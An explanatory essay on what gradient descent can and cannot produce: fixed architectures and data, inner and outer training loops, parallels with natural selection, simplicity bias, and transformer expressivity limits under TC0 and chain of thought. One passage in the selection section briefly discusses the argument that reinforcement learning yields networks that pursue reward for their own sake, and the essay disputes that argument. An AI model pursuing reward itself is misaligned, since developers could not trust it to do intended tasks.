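# Gradient descent as a selection mechanism: what fixed architectures and fixed training data can and cannot produce

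## What is held fixed when a network is trained?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which may represent a photograph or a sentence, and returns another list. It computes the output using many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights and passes on a single number. The network's architecture is the layout of these units, meaning how many layers they form and which layer feeds which. People choose the architecture before training, which then sets the weights, starting from random values.

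The large language models behind today's chatbots are networks of this kind. They range from under a billion weights to many trillions, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. A language model predicts the next token of a text. After the words "so long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In this example, the loss is about 0.82 if the next token is "all" and about 2.53 if it is "that".

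### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard method for lowering the loss. For every weight it computes a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed where they were. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small distance against its own slope:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

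*Gradient Descent*, a university lecture (Çöltekin, 2026), illustrates this with a model that multiplies its input by a single weight *w*. The model has two training examples, in which the correct output is 1 for input 4 and 2 for input 2. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, (4*w* − 1)² + (2*w* − 2)² = 20*w*² − 16*w* + 5, and its slope is 40*w* − 16.

Gradient descent starts at *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.01. The loss is 5 and the slope is −16, so the new weight is 0 − 0.01 × (−16) = 0.16, and the loss drops to about 2.95. At 0.16 the slope is −9.6, so the second step moves the weight to 0.256 and the loss drops to about 2.21. The third step moves the weight to about 0.314. The steps shrink as the weight approaches 0.4, where the slope is zero.

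The loss falls at each step because, to a first approximation, a step changes it by minus the step size times the squared length of the gradient, which is never positive. The review *Machine Learning (2025)* points out that this approximation holds only if the step is small enough. In the example, it predicts a first drop of 2.56, but the actual drop is 2.05. With a step size of 0.05, the weight alternates between 0 and 0.8 indefinitely. With any larger step size, it moves further from the minimum at each step.

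Training a large network applies the same arithmetic to billions of weights at once. Practitioners usually compute the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step rather than the whole dataset. Most also add refinements such as momentum, which makes larger changes to a weight that has kept moving in one direction.

### What the step leaves alone

The lowest loss the model can reach in the example is 1.8, at *w* = 0.4. The model only multiplies its input by *w*, so its graph is a straight line through the origin, and no such line passes through both training examples. If the model had a second weight *b* and computed *wx* + *b*, the values *w* = −0.5 and *b* = 3 would fit both exactly. Gradient descent cannot add *b*, because it only changes the values of weights the model already has.

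The training data are also fixed. Without the second example the best weight would be 0.25, but the update rule doesn't add or remove examples. It doesn't change the loss either. If the designer had summed absolute errors instead of squared ones, the best weight for the same two examples would again be 0.25, which fits the first exactly and misses the second by 1.5. The designer also sets the step size.

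Gradient descent changes a network's weights but not the architecture, the training distribution (the source of the examples and how often each kind appears), the loss (or reward, where training uses one), or the learning rule. Adjusting the weights is the inner loop of training, and choosing the four fixed things is the outer loop.

The pair of terms comes from research on meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* writes the two loops as one minimisation inside another, which in slightly simplified notation is

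*ω*\* = arg min over *ω* of *L*( arg min over *w* of *L*ω(*w*, training data) )

The inner "arg min" is a training run, which finds the weights *w* with the lowest loss on the training data under the outer settings *ω*. The outer one compares the trained networks on test data and keeps the settings that did best. The settings that allow the lowest training loss may not be the ones that do best on test data. Suppose a third example, absent from training, has the input 6 and the right answer 2.4. The one-weight model, which fitted its training data badly, gets it exactly right, but the two-weight model, which fitted perfectly, returns 0. An outer loop that tests on the third example would keep the simpler architecture.

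The outer loop largely supplies the inner loop with inductive biases, which are tendencies to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In conventional machine learning, according to *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks (2024)*, researchers design the learning algorithm by hand and have to assume its biases before training starts. An outer loop can automate this process, and it can be very crude. Under the definition in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks (2020)*, even trying random settings and keeping the best could count as an outer loop. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations (2020)* treats evolution as an outer loop that tunes the biases with which organisms start to learn.

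People have mostly run the outer loop for neural networks, and in late 2026 they still do, with considerable help from AI. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents finished, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but it also called people "a core part of the AI research loop". The ideas have come mainly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Anthropic reports that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from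 under 1% in February, but always under human supervision, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

### Fixed in a run, fixed across generations, frozen in use

"Fixed" can mean that the outer choices stay the same during one training run. But a modern language model goes through several kinds of training in a row. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Further stages teach it to follow instructions and to give the sort of answer that people prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, and those that score well become more likely. Labs now use RL heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Much of this last stage strengthens the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The weights carry over from each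 stage to the next, but developers change the data and the loss in between, so a finished model is the product of several fixed settings.

"Fixed" can also mean, much more strictly, that the choices stay the same from one generation of models to the next. Some choices have come close to this. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is still the core of modern language models, though developers have altered many of its details.

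Training data has not stayed fixed from one model to the next. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked on OpenAI's early language models, and he described the change to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. As he remembers it, GPT-1 learned from about a billion words of literary text, and getting better at that text did not carry over well to other kinds. Generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, for which the team collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. This is one participant's recollection, and GPT-2 was also a much larger network, so the broader data cannot explain all of the improvement. But it shows why data that is fixed during a run must be distinguished from data that is fixed across runs. Gradient descent ran on a fixed distribution both times, and a limit that held for GPT-1 was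 overcome because people changed the distribution between runs. Somebody who says that "training on fixed data cannot produce X" may therefore be right about a single run but wrong about successive models.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stop changing, but the model can still adapt. If the input contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a language model will often pick up the pattern and continue it. This is called in-context learning. Only the context and the network's internal activity change, and Jurafsky and Martin stress that whatever the model learned is lost when the conversation ends.

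Amodei gives an early case that resembles the one-weight example above. He would type in a list of house prices and floor areas, and the model would complete the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers. The fit was "not great", in his words, but the model produced it without a gradient step.

*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning (2019)* gives a reason why this can happen. Training can shape a network's weights into a learning algorithm, which runs in the network's activity and keeps learning while the weights stay frozen. The terms shift in that literature, where the training of the weights is called the *outer* loop and the learning it produces inside the network is called the *inner* loop.

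### What would count as a general capability

Whether a fixed setup can produce broad abilities depends on what "broad" means. One test is performance on kinds of task that were absent from training, but this test is hard to apply to a model trained on much of the web. Amodei says of the house prices that the model had "never seen that exact thing before". That may well be true of the exact list, but lists of prices and areas are common on the web.

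The other test is how fast a system acquires new skills, and its best-known statement is François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience, and the difficulty of the generalisation. The definition accounts for priors and experience because a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can make a system as skilled at a given task as the budget allows, and the resulting score is then little evidence of the system's own ability to generalise.

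For the same reason, Chollet distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. A spreadsheet task may never have appeared in a model's training, but if the developers anticipated such tasks and prepared the model for them, they did part of the generalising. ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, builds on this when it defines artificial general intelligence as a system that matches "the learning efficiency of humans".

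Chollet's framework also treats a trained network with frozen weights as a "skill program", a product of intelligence that may have little intelligence of its own. On that view, we should measure the process that made the network, including the people who ran it. But a frozen network that learns a new task from its input, as in in-context learning, is acquiring a skill. The speed test therefore applies to both the training process and the finished model, and the results may be very different, because pretraining uses trillions of tokens, far more words than any person ever encounters, while a prompt may hold three examples.

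*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that Chollet's definition may tie generality so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures skill at those puzzles. It finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance alone, which can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one. The two tests are most useful together, since a system can pass one and do badly on the other.

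Amodei thinks the outer choices require very little cleverness. Since 2017 he has held that only a few things matter: computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of measures for numerical stability. He thinks RL is now following the same course as pretraining, with narrow results at first and general ones once the tasks are broad enough. Broad data and a scalable objective are outer choices, but on his account people can settle them once in a general way and leave the rest to scale.

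It is unclear whether the inner loop of training is enough once people have made the outer choices, such as the data and the reward, or whether those choices must keep changing. The doubt arises because the world can depart from the training setup. Someone then has to supply new data or a new reward, and to do that well they must already understand the new situation, which is a large part of what a general learner is supposed to do for itself.

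## In what sense does gradient descent select?

Writers on machine learning often say that training "selects" a network, by analogy with natural selection. One version of this analogy is exact, because the equation biologists use for the change of a trait under selection has the same form as a gradient step. But the word also suggests things that do not happen in training, such as competition between networks, and some arguments about what training can produce depend on assuming that they do.

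### The equations of natural selection

Suppose a population contains variants that differ in some trait, such as beak length, and that leave different numbers of offspring. Dividing a variant's number of offspring by the population average gives its relative fitness. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, gives the change in the average trait from one generation to the next:

change in mean trait = Cov(relative fitness, trait) + E(relative fitness × change from parent to offspring)

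Cov is the covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more offspring. E is an average over the population.

If three networks have one weight each, at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and leave no copies, one copy and two copies respectively, the average weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.167. The covariance between weight and number of copies is about 0.067, which accounts for the whole change because the copies are exact. If every copy's weight came out 0.01 too low, the E term would subtract 0.01.

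Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average, so it holds for any population. It becomes informative when we write the covariance as the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example these are 0.0067 and 10, and their product is again 0.067.

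Russell Lande's equation, from the 1970s, applies this to many traits at once. Here it is beside the gradient step:

change in mean traits = heritable variation × slope of log mean fitness

change in weights = −step size × slope of loss

The signs differ because biologists describe a climb towards high fitness, while engineers describe a descent towards low loss. Heritable variation corresponds to the step size in gradient descent.

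The one-weight model of the previous section shows how close the match is. At a weight of 0 its loss had a slope of −16, and a step size of 0.01 moved the weight to 0.16. Suppose a population of such models has weights in a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 0.01, and log fitness equals minus the loss. Multiplying the variance by the slope of log fitness at the centre also gives 0.16. The population's average moves only 0.114, because Lande's equation uses the slope of the log of the population's mean fitness, which is gentler (11.4) because the loss is curved. When the variance and step size are both a hundred times smaller, the population moves 0.00159 and the gradient step is 0.00160. The two agree closely when the population is narrow compared with the distance over which the slope changes. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) states this condition in general form.

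### Selection with a single network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, showed that selection can work with a single network instead of a population. Their procedure never computes a gradient. It adds a small random number to each weight and measures the loss again. If the loss fell, it keeps the change. If the loss rose, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the rise grows, and otherwise restores the old weights.

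A single weight shows why this imitates gradient descent. Let the loss have slope *s*, and let the random change be +*ε* or −*ε* with equal chance. If *s* is positive, the change of −*ε* lowers the loss and always survives. The change of +*ε* raises the loss by about *sε* and survives with probability of about 1 − *βsε*, where *β* is the strictness of the test. The average move is

½(−*ε*) + ½*ε*(1 − *βsε*) = −½*βsε*²

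If the random changes have variance *σ*², this comes to −(*βσ*²/2) × *s*, which is a gradient step with a step size of *βσ*²/2. The scatter around the average acts as added noise. When the test is so strict that it rejects every rise, the average move still points down the slope, but its length no longer depends on the steepness.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this on a network with 90 weights that learned a sine curve. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed the path of gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average of 100 runs was almost the same as the network gradient descent produced. The match weakened as the mutations grew. Larger mutations could still train a network, but along a different path, and very large ones could not train it in any practical time.

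These results concern averages, and a single run also moves a great deal sideways. Under the strictest test, an accepted change to *N* weights has a length of about *σ*√*N*, of which only about 0.8*σ* points straight downhill. That is about 1/108 of the length for the network with 7,489 weights, and it would be about 1/800,000 for a network the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Gradient descent avoids this waste through backpropagation, which computes the slope for every weight in one backward pass through the network. In the essay *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman calls this a vastly more efficient way to calculate the update that natural selection makes. Buckman also compares pretraining to human evolution and in-context learning to the learning of a single person.

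Frank extends the likeness to most learning algorithms by writing every update in one form:

change = **M** × **f** + **b** + noise

Here **f** is the force, usually a slope, and **M** rescales it. In biology **M** is the table of variances, and in plain gradient descent it is the step size. The bias **b** covers effects such as momentum. As a population narrows to a point, its regression slopes become gradients and its average becomes a single list of weights. Gradient descent has no population, but Frank identifies a substitute in Adam, a widely used refinement that draws on the series of weights it has recently passed through. Adam uses variation over time where evolution uses variation among individuals. The law is a notation that fits nearly every learning method, and Frank says plainly that it is not an empirical hypothesis. Its fit to gradient descent is therefore no evidence about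 what gradient descent can find.

Grimmer sets a harder test, asking which training methods would count as faithful simulations of an asexual population. In Grimmer's account the step size is the variance of the lineage under study, and the random drift per generation has to have a variance of

mutation variance − increase in step size

A falling step size therefore requires extra noise, and a step size cannot grow by more than the mutation variance in one generation. Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their strictness setting from physics, where it is an inverse temperature. Engineers normally reduce the step size during training, so the mutation rate or the temperature would have to fall on a schedule, and there is no biological reason for this. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches of data, passes Grimmer's test if the right noise is added. Adam passes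 only after a change to its momentum term. Ordinary training runs don't add this noise, so they resemble evolution but don't simulate it.

### Where the likeness fails

A natural population contains many variants at once. Some may be useless now and valuable after the climate changes, and lineages with very different designs compete directly. Gradient descent overwrites a single network at every step, so it keeps no reserve of variants and never compares its network with a differently organised one that might do better. But its feedback is much more detailed. An animal's number of offspring is a single measure of the whole animal, whereas backpropagation turns the loss into a separate signal for each weight.

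Whether a process without a population counts as selection is partly a matter of definition. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that it does if the system varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the ones just before it. The resemblance matters because it lets progress accumulate. Guessing a 23-letter phrase afresh every second would take about 10²⁵ years, but keeping each correct letter cuts this to about ten minutes. Arthur counts SGD as selection because weights change quickly where the loss is steep and hardly at all near an optimum. To the objection that these changes are not random, since the gradient directs them, Arthur replies that breeders also direct variation and their work still meets the standard conditions for evolution by selection.

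The word "select" is more misleading when it suggests a free choice among all networks with a low loss. Each step leads only to a nearby network, so training cannot reach a high-scoring network if everything around it scores badly. A network that would score well is therefore not necessarily a likely product of training. Some people argue that reinforcement learning must select for a network that pursues reward for its own sake because such a network would earn a high reward, but that does not show that training can reach it.

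A word puzzle that Arthur uses for a related point illustrates this. The player must turn HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time, with every step a real word. One route goes through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. For some pairs of words no route exists, however desirable the last word may be. Similarly, anyone arguing that training will produce a certain kind of network has to consider the route to that network as well as its score.

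### Which of the fitting networks does training find?

Large networks can usually fit their training data in many ways, only some of which work on new data. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained small networks to fit 11 examples while failing on five others. Ordinary training rarely finds such solutions, and one explanation for this gives "selection" a second meaning.

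Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Consider a unit that multiplies its input by a weight *u*, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by a weight *v*. For positive inputs, every setting with a negative *u* gives zero, whatever *v* is. If the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve around zero, half of all settings compute this function. The unit doubles its input only when *u* × *v* equals exactly 2, which is true only along a curve in the space of settings. If training reaches a more or less random network among those that fit the data, that network will usually compute a function that takes up a large share of weight space, and such functions tend to be simple.

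*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) supported this with small networks learning true-or-false functions. Two variants of SGD found particular functions about as often as uniform sampling among the perfectly fitting weights would have. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, repeated the comparison over a range of architectures and datasets. The probability that SGD found a given function correlated "remarkably well" with the function's probability under random weights, though settings such as batch size and learning rate caused smaller differences. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object that the approximation Mingard used to estimate the random-weight probabilities relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, and does not carry over directly to practical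 ones. They also summarise a 2025 follow-up by Mingard and others, which found that a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity grows. Changing the random weights to weaken this preference for simple functions made the networks generalise worse.

A short calculation, following Pakman and colleagues, shows why such a preference helps. A guess-and-check learner draws random weights until it finds a setting that fits the training data. Suppose a random draw gives the right function one time in a million. The learner then needs, on average, at most about a million draws. A wrong function that errs on at least a tenth of cases has at most about a one in 100 million chance of fitting 175 random examples, so the chance that any of the million draws gives such a function and fits is at most about 1%. If the right function were a thousand times rarer, 66 more examples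 would restore the same odds. Because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, a learner that doesn't use gradients can generalise from modest data, provided the right function is not too rare.

Chiang and colleagues ran the first test with real guess-and-check, using only 2 to 32 training examples. The method is impractical with many more, since a function drawn at random fits 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion tries. On these small training sets, guess-and-check had test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and they concluded that the shape of the loss landscape can explain generalisation without any special contribution from gradient descent.

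Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disputed this, attributing the result to how the experiment initialised the networks and normalised the loss. In their own tests, guess-and-check did worse than SGD, and widening the networks improved SGD's results but not those of guess-and-check. Yang and others (2026) later used much more data and a method from molecular simulation, and found that in many models the typical network that fit the training data generalised as well as a carefully trained one, or better.

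Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used three networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, two with about 76,000 weights and one with about 152,000. For each network, they estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training images perfectly reach each level of test accuracy. A single estimate took up to 645 hours. The table gives the test accuracy of the typical perfectly fitting network and of networks trained by gradient descent, for their basic architecture, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

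| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On digits, gradient descent's lead shrinks from 30 points to 13.5. From this, Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate, which they think resolves the dispute. Their results only partly support this conclusion. On digits, the typical fitting network makes about 1.7 times as many mistakes as the trained one with 30 images, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from about 1.7 to 1.4. The experiments also stop at 600 images and use an unusual kind of weight, so they don't show whether the lead vanishes at the scale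 of modern training.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that guess-and-check always generalizes well. The researchers studied a simplified network that must reconstruct a simply structured table of numbers from too few measurements. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data, but improves until it is perfect as a purely linear version gets deeper. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

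The architecture therefore accounts for much of the bias toward simple functions. Gradient descent adds a bias of its own, and the relative contribution of each varies with width, depth and the amount of data. People choose both the architecture and the optimizer before training starts, so both biases are inductive in the sense of the previous section.

### Three limits

Selection can only choose from a set of candidates. For gradient descent, the candidates are all the functions that some setting of the weights can compute, which is why the one-weight model could not fit both of its training examples. Evolution is less restricted, since mutations can lengthen a genome, whereas a gradient step never adds a weight. In a large network, however, the limit may matter less than it seems to, because the candidates include networks that learn from their input. A skill missing from the frozen weights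 can therefore still appear when the network is used.

Selection also depends on a signal. Suppose a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and *x*₂ is zero in every training example. The slope for *w*₂ is then zero at every step, so plain gradient descent leaves *w*₂ at its random starting value. If *x*₂ is 1 in later use, the model adds that random number to its answer. The slope can also be zero for other reasons. Grimmer imagines a maze with flat corridors, deadly walls and an exit to higher fitness. Mutation spreads an evolving population along the corridors until some members reach the exit, but a single network that follows only the slope stays where it started. In Lande's equation, the missing factor can also be variation. Selection cannot change a population of identical individuals, however steep the slope.

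Selection also cannot separate candidates that score the same on its test. The networks that Chiang and colleagues trained to fail on five examples fitted the other 11 as well as a good network would, so a loss computed on those 11 gives no reason to prefer the good one. Which function training finds then depends on the path of training and on how much weight space each function fills. The network generalises when the simple function that these favour is also the right one. If that function is wrong, training longer on the same examples supplies no evidence against it, so somebody has to add an example on which it differs from the right one, or change the architecture or the training method so that training favours the right one.

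## Which tasks can a fixed architecture not carry out?

An architecture's expressivity is the range of functions it can compute with different weights. A transformer is far more expressive than the one-weight model, but its number of layers still limits what it can compute.

### A fixed number of layers

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its input, and each layer updates all the lists in two stages. First, attention gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the tokens' content. Then a small network processes each position separately. The layer updates all positions at the same time, so it can do a great deal of work in parallel, but any step that needs the result of another has to wait for the next layer. A model with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of these updates before it produces a token, whether its input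 has ten tokens or ten thousand.

Complexity theorists describe machines of this kind as circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and the threshold gate, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set value.

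A threshold circuit can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, in two layers at any string length. Gates with two inputs would combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, with one more round each time the string doubles in length. The first layer of the threshold circuit has one gate for each number *k* from 1 to the length of the string, which outputs 1 if there are at least *k* ones. The second layer adds these outputs with alternating signs, and the sum is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1101, which has three ones, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1.

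A single pass through a transformer fits inside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. Attention needs sums and divisions, which these circuits can do in constant depth, so they can imitate each layer of the network with a fixed number of layers of gates, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026). The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results put transformers inside TC0 when they answer in one pass. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), this holds even if the network stores its numbers with more digits as the input grows. If the number of digits stays fixed, the limit drops to AC0, the same class without threshold gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 cannot compute parity, so such a transformer cannot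 compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings in one pass.

### A task that needs more rounds

Evaluating a nested true/false formula seems to need more than a fixed depth. Take

((true and false) or (true and true)) and ((false or true) and (true or false))

This formula has eight leaves, the individual true and false values. The first round of evaluation gives false, true, true and true. The second combines these into true and true, and the third gives the answer, true. Each round halves the number of values, so a formula of this shape with 1,024 leaves needs 10 rounds and one with 1,048,576 leaves needs 20. The number of layers in the network is fixed, so at one round per layer, a 12-layer network can evaluate formulas of this shape with up to 4,096 leaves.

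A layer could do several rounds at once if its small network stored a table of outcomes. For a given arrangement of operators, a table covering three rounds has 256 entries, but one covering six rounds has 2⁶⁴, so such tables only postpone the problem.

Counting rounds does not prove that the task is impossible. Parity also seems to need more rounds for longer strings, but threshold gates can avoid them. A stronger argument uses a second class, NC1. Its circuits have gates with a limited number of inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does for formulas. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating nested formulas is NC1-complete, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple circuit can rewrite any instance of another NC1 problem as a formula to evaluate. If threshold circuits of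 fixed depth could evaluate every formula, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a transformer cannot evaluate arbitrarily large formulas in one pass depends on this assumption. So does the same claim about other NC1-complete tasks, such as following five objects through a long series of swaps. The proofs that a single pass stays within TC0 do not depend on it, and neither does Buss's theorem.

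A proof does not seem close. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits a central open problem and notes that none are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives no technique for separating traditional classes.

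Widely held beliefs in this field can also be wrong. The same two companies recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving certain logic puzzles takes time that grows exponentially with their size. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that he raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP proof.

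### Writing down the intermediate values

Chain of thought lifts the limit because each token the model writes joins its input, and the next token gets a fresh pass through all the layers. The formula with eight leaves contains seven operations, and the model can write down their results in order. Each result depends on only two earlier values and an operator, so no step gets harder as the formula grows. The output does get longer, because the model writes one value at a time while a circuit performs all the operations of a round together. For a formula with 1,048,576 leaves, a circuit needs 20 rounds, but the model has to write 1,048,575 values.

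Writing out steps works for much more than formulas. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) summarises a 2024 result that *T* written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with *T* gates. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer. The proofs use the written tokens to record the machine's state and memory, and each new token carries out part of the machine's next operation. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they otherwise could not.

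### Working at every length

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them from examples of limited length, and the weights then have to work on longer examples. Good performance on examples longer than those in training is called length generalisation. It is one form of out-of-distribution generalisation, which means good performance on cases that are absent or rare in the training distribution.

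Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that much of the benefit of chain of thought disappears under this stricter requirement. They used an idealised learner, which sees every correct chain of thought up to some length and picks a simple transformer that fits them all. They also used C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can do when they pass information between positions only by counting the earlier positions that have some property. Earlier work had shown that if a task has a C-RASP program, the idealised learner finds a solution that also works on longer inputs.

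Kraus and colleagues proved that if such programs can produce every step of a chain of thought for a yes-or-no task, the task is in TC0, however long the chain is. For a task outside TC0, the idealised learner therefore fails on sufficiently longer chains, whatever length it trains on. The result assumes a fixed, finite set of tokens and covers the usual positional encodings.

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, attributes this limit to how little information each step can gather from the preceding text. A count over a million tokens fits in about 20 bits, which have about a million possible values, few enough for a wide circuit of fixed depth to cover all at once. Wei concludes that a longer chain doesn't help, because the bottleneck is the amount of information per step.

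To evaluate a formula, the model has to fetch the value of one particular sub-formula, perhaps thousands of tokens back, and it cannot identify that value by counting. Kraus and colleagues name two such obstacles, copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest entry when a trace records the same item many times.

Wei applies the theorem to language. English sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" can encode any true/false formula, so interpreting them is at least as hard as evaluating formulas. Wei argues that if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a pure transformer cannot learn from finite data to interpret these sentences at every depth of nesting. It can only learn a "mirage", which matches the correct rule up to some depth but not beyond it.

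In support of the theorem, Wei cites the SLOG benchmark, on which transformers score 40.6% in categories that require transferring structure. Hybrid systems score 70.8% because the network only labels which words combine, and a hand-built engine computes the meaning. This gap is weak evidence for the theorem because SLOG tests nesting only up to depth 12. A large enough transformer of fixed depth could express the right answers there, as Wei accepts for any finite test. The theorem does not apply at these depths, so the transformers' low score must come from what they learned.

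### Two theorems that seem to conflict

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) appears to prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can learn to solve an NC1-complete task through chain of thought, and that it can then solve longer problems than those it was trained on.

Huang and colleagues study problems made of clauses such as *b* = −*a* and *c* = +*b*, together with a starting value for *a*. The model has to work out each variable's value in turn. In harder versions the operations are permutations, which affects how well the model handles problems longer than those it was trained on. On a clock with six hours, exactly one of the six rotations takes 2 to 4. Among the 120 permutations of five objects, 24 take position 2 to position 4. Huang and colleagues call the clock-like case "simply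 transitive", and there a model trained on short problems also solves much longer ones. With permutations, attention spreads over distracting clauses, and the model only solves problems up to a constant multiple of its training length.

The two results use different assumptions:

- **Names.** Each step in Huang and colleagues' task has its own variable name, and the supply of names grows with the problem, as Kraus and colleagues point out. A name lets the model find one particular earlier value, which counting over a fixed set of tokens does not.
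- **Maximum length.** Huang and colleagues guarantee success up to a maximum length set in advance, whereas Kraus and colleagues ask for a single solution that keeps working as lengths grow without limit.
- **Training data.** For permutations, Huang and colleagues reach the maximum length through repeated self-training. The model writes solutions to problems twice as long as the ones it last trained on, and then trains on them. The training data therefore change from stage to stage.

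Token positions do not explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues use no position information and Kraus and colleagues also cover the case without it.

Kraus and colleagues also show that they can remove the limit by attaching a unique "signpost" token to each memory cell and having the model record only changes of value. If the supply of signposts grows with the problem, the idealised learner can imitate any Turing machine at every length, with a trace only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) also gets past the limit, using a special encoding of relative positions, though Kraus and colleagues say that nobody has yet used such encodings to train language models.

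Kraus and colleagues also tested their recipe by training transformers with 25 million weights on chains of up to 30 tokens and testing them on chains of up to 60. Signposts greatly improved formula evaluation and the tracking of permutations. On parity, recording changes of value gave robust results at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain of thought failed. Parity is in TC0, so a transformer can fail even on a task below the limit if the steps have the wrong format. A real model accepts inputs only up to some length *N*, so *N*/2 signposts would be enough in practice. Kraus and colleagues leave open how gradient descent can reliably learn to use them.

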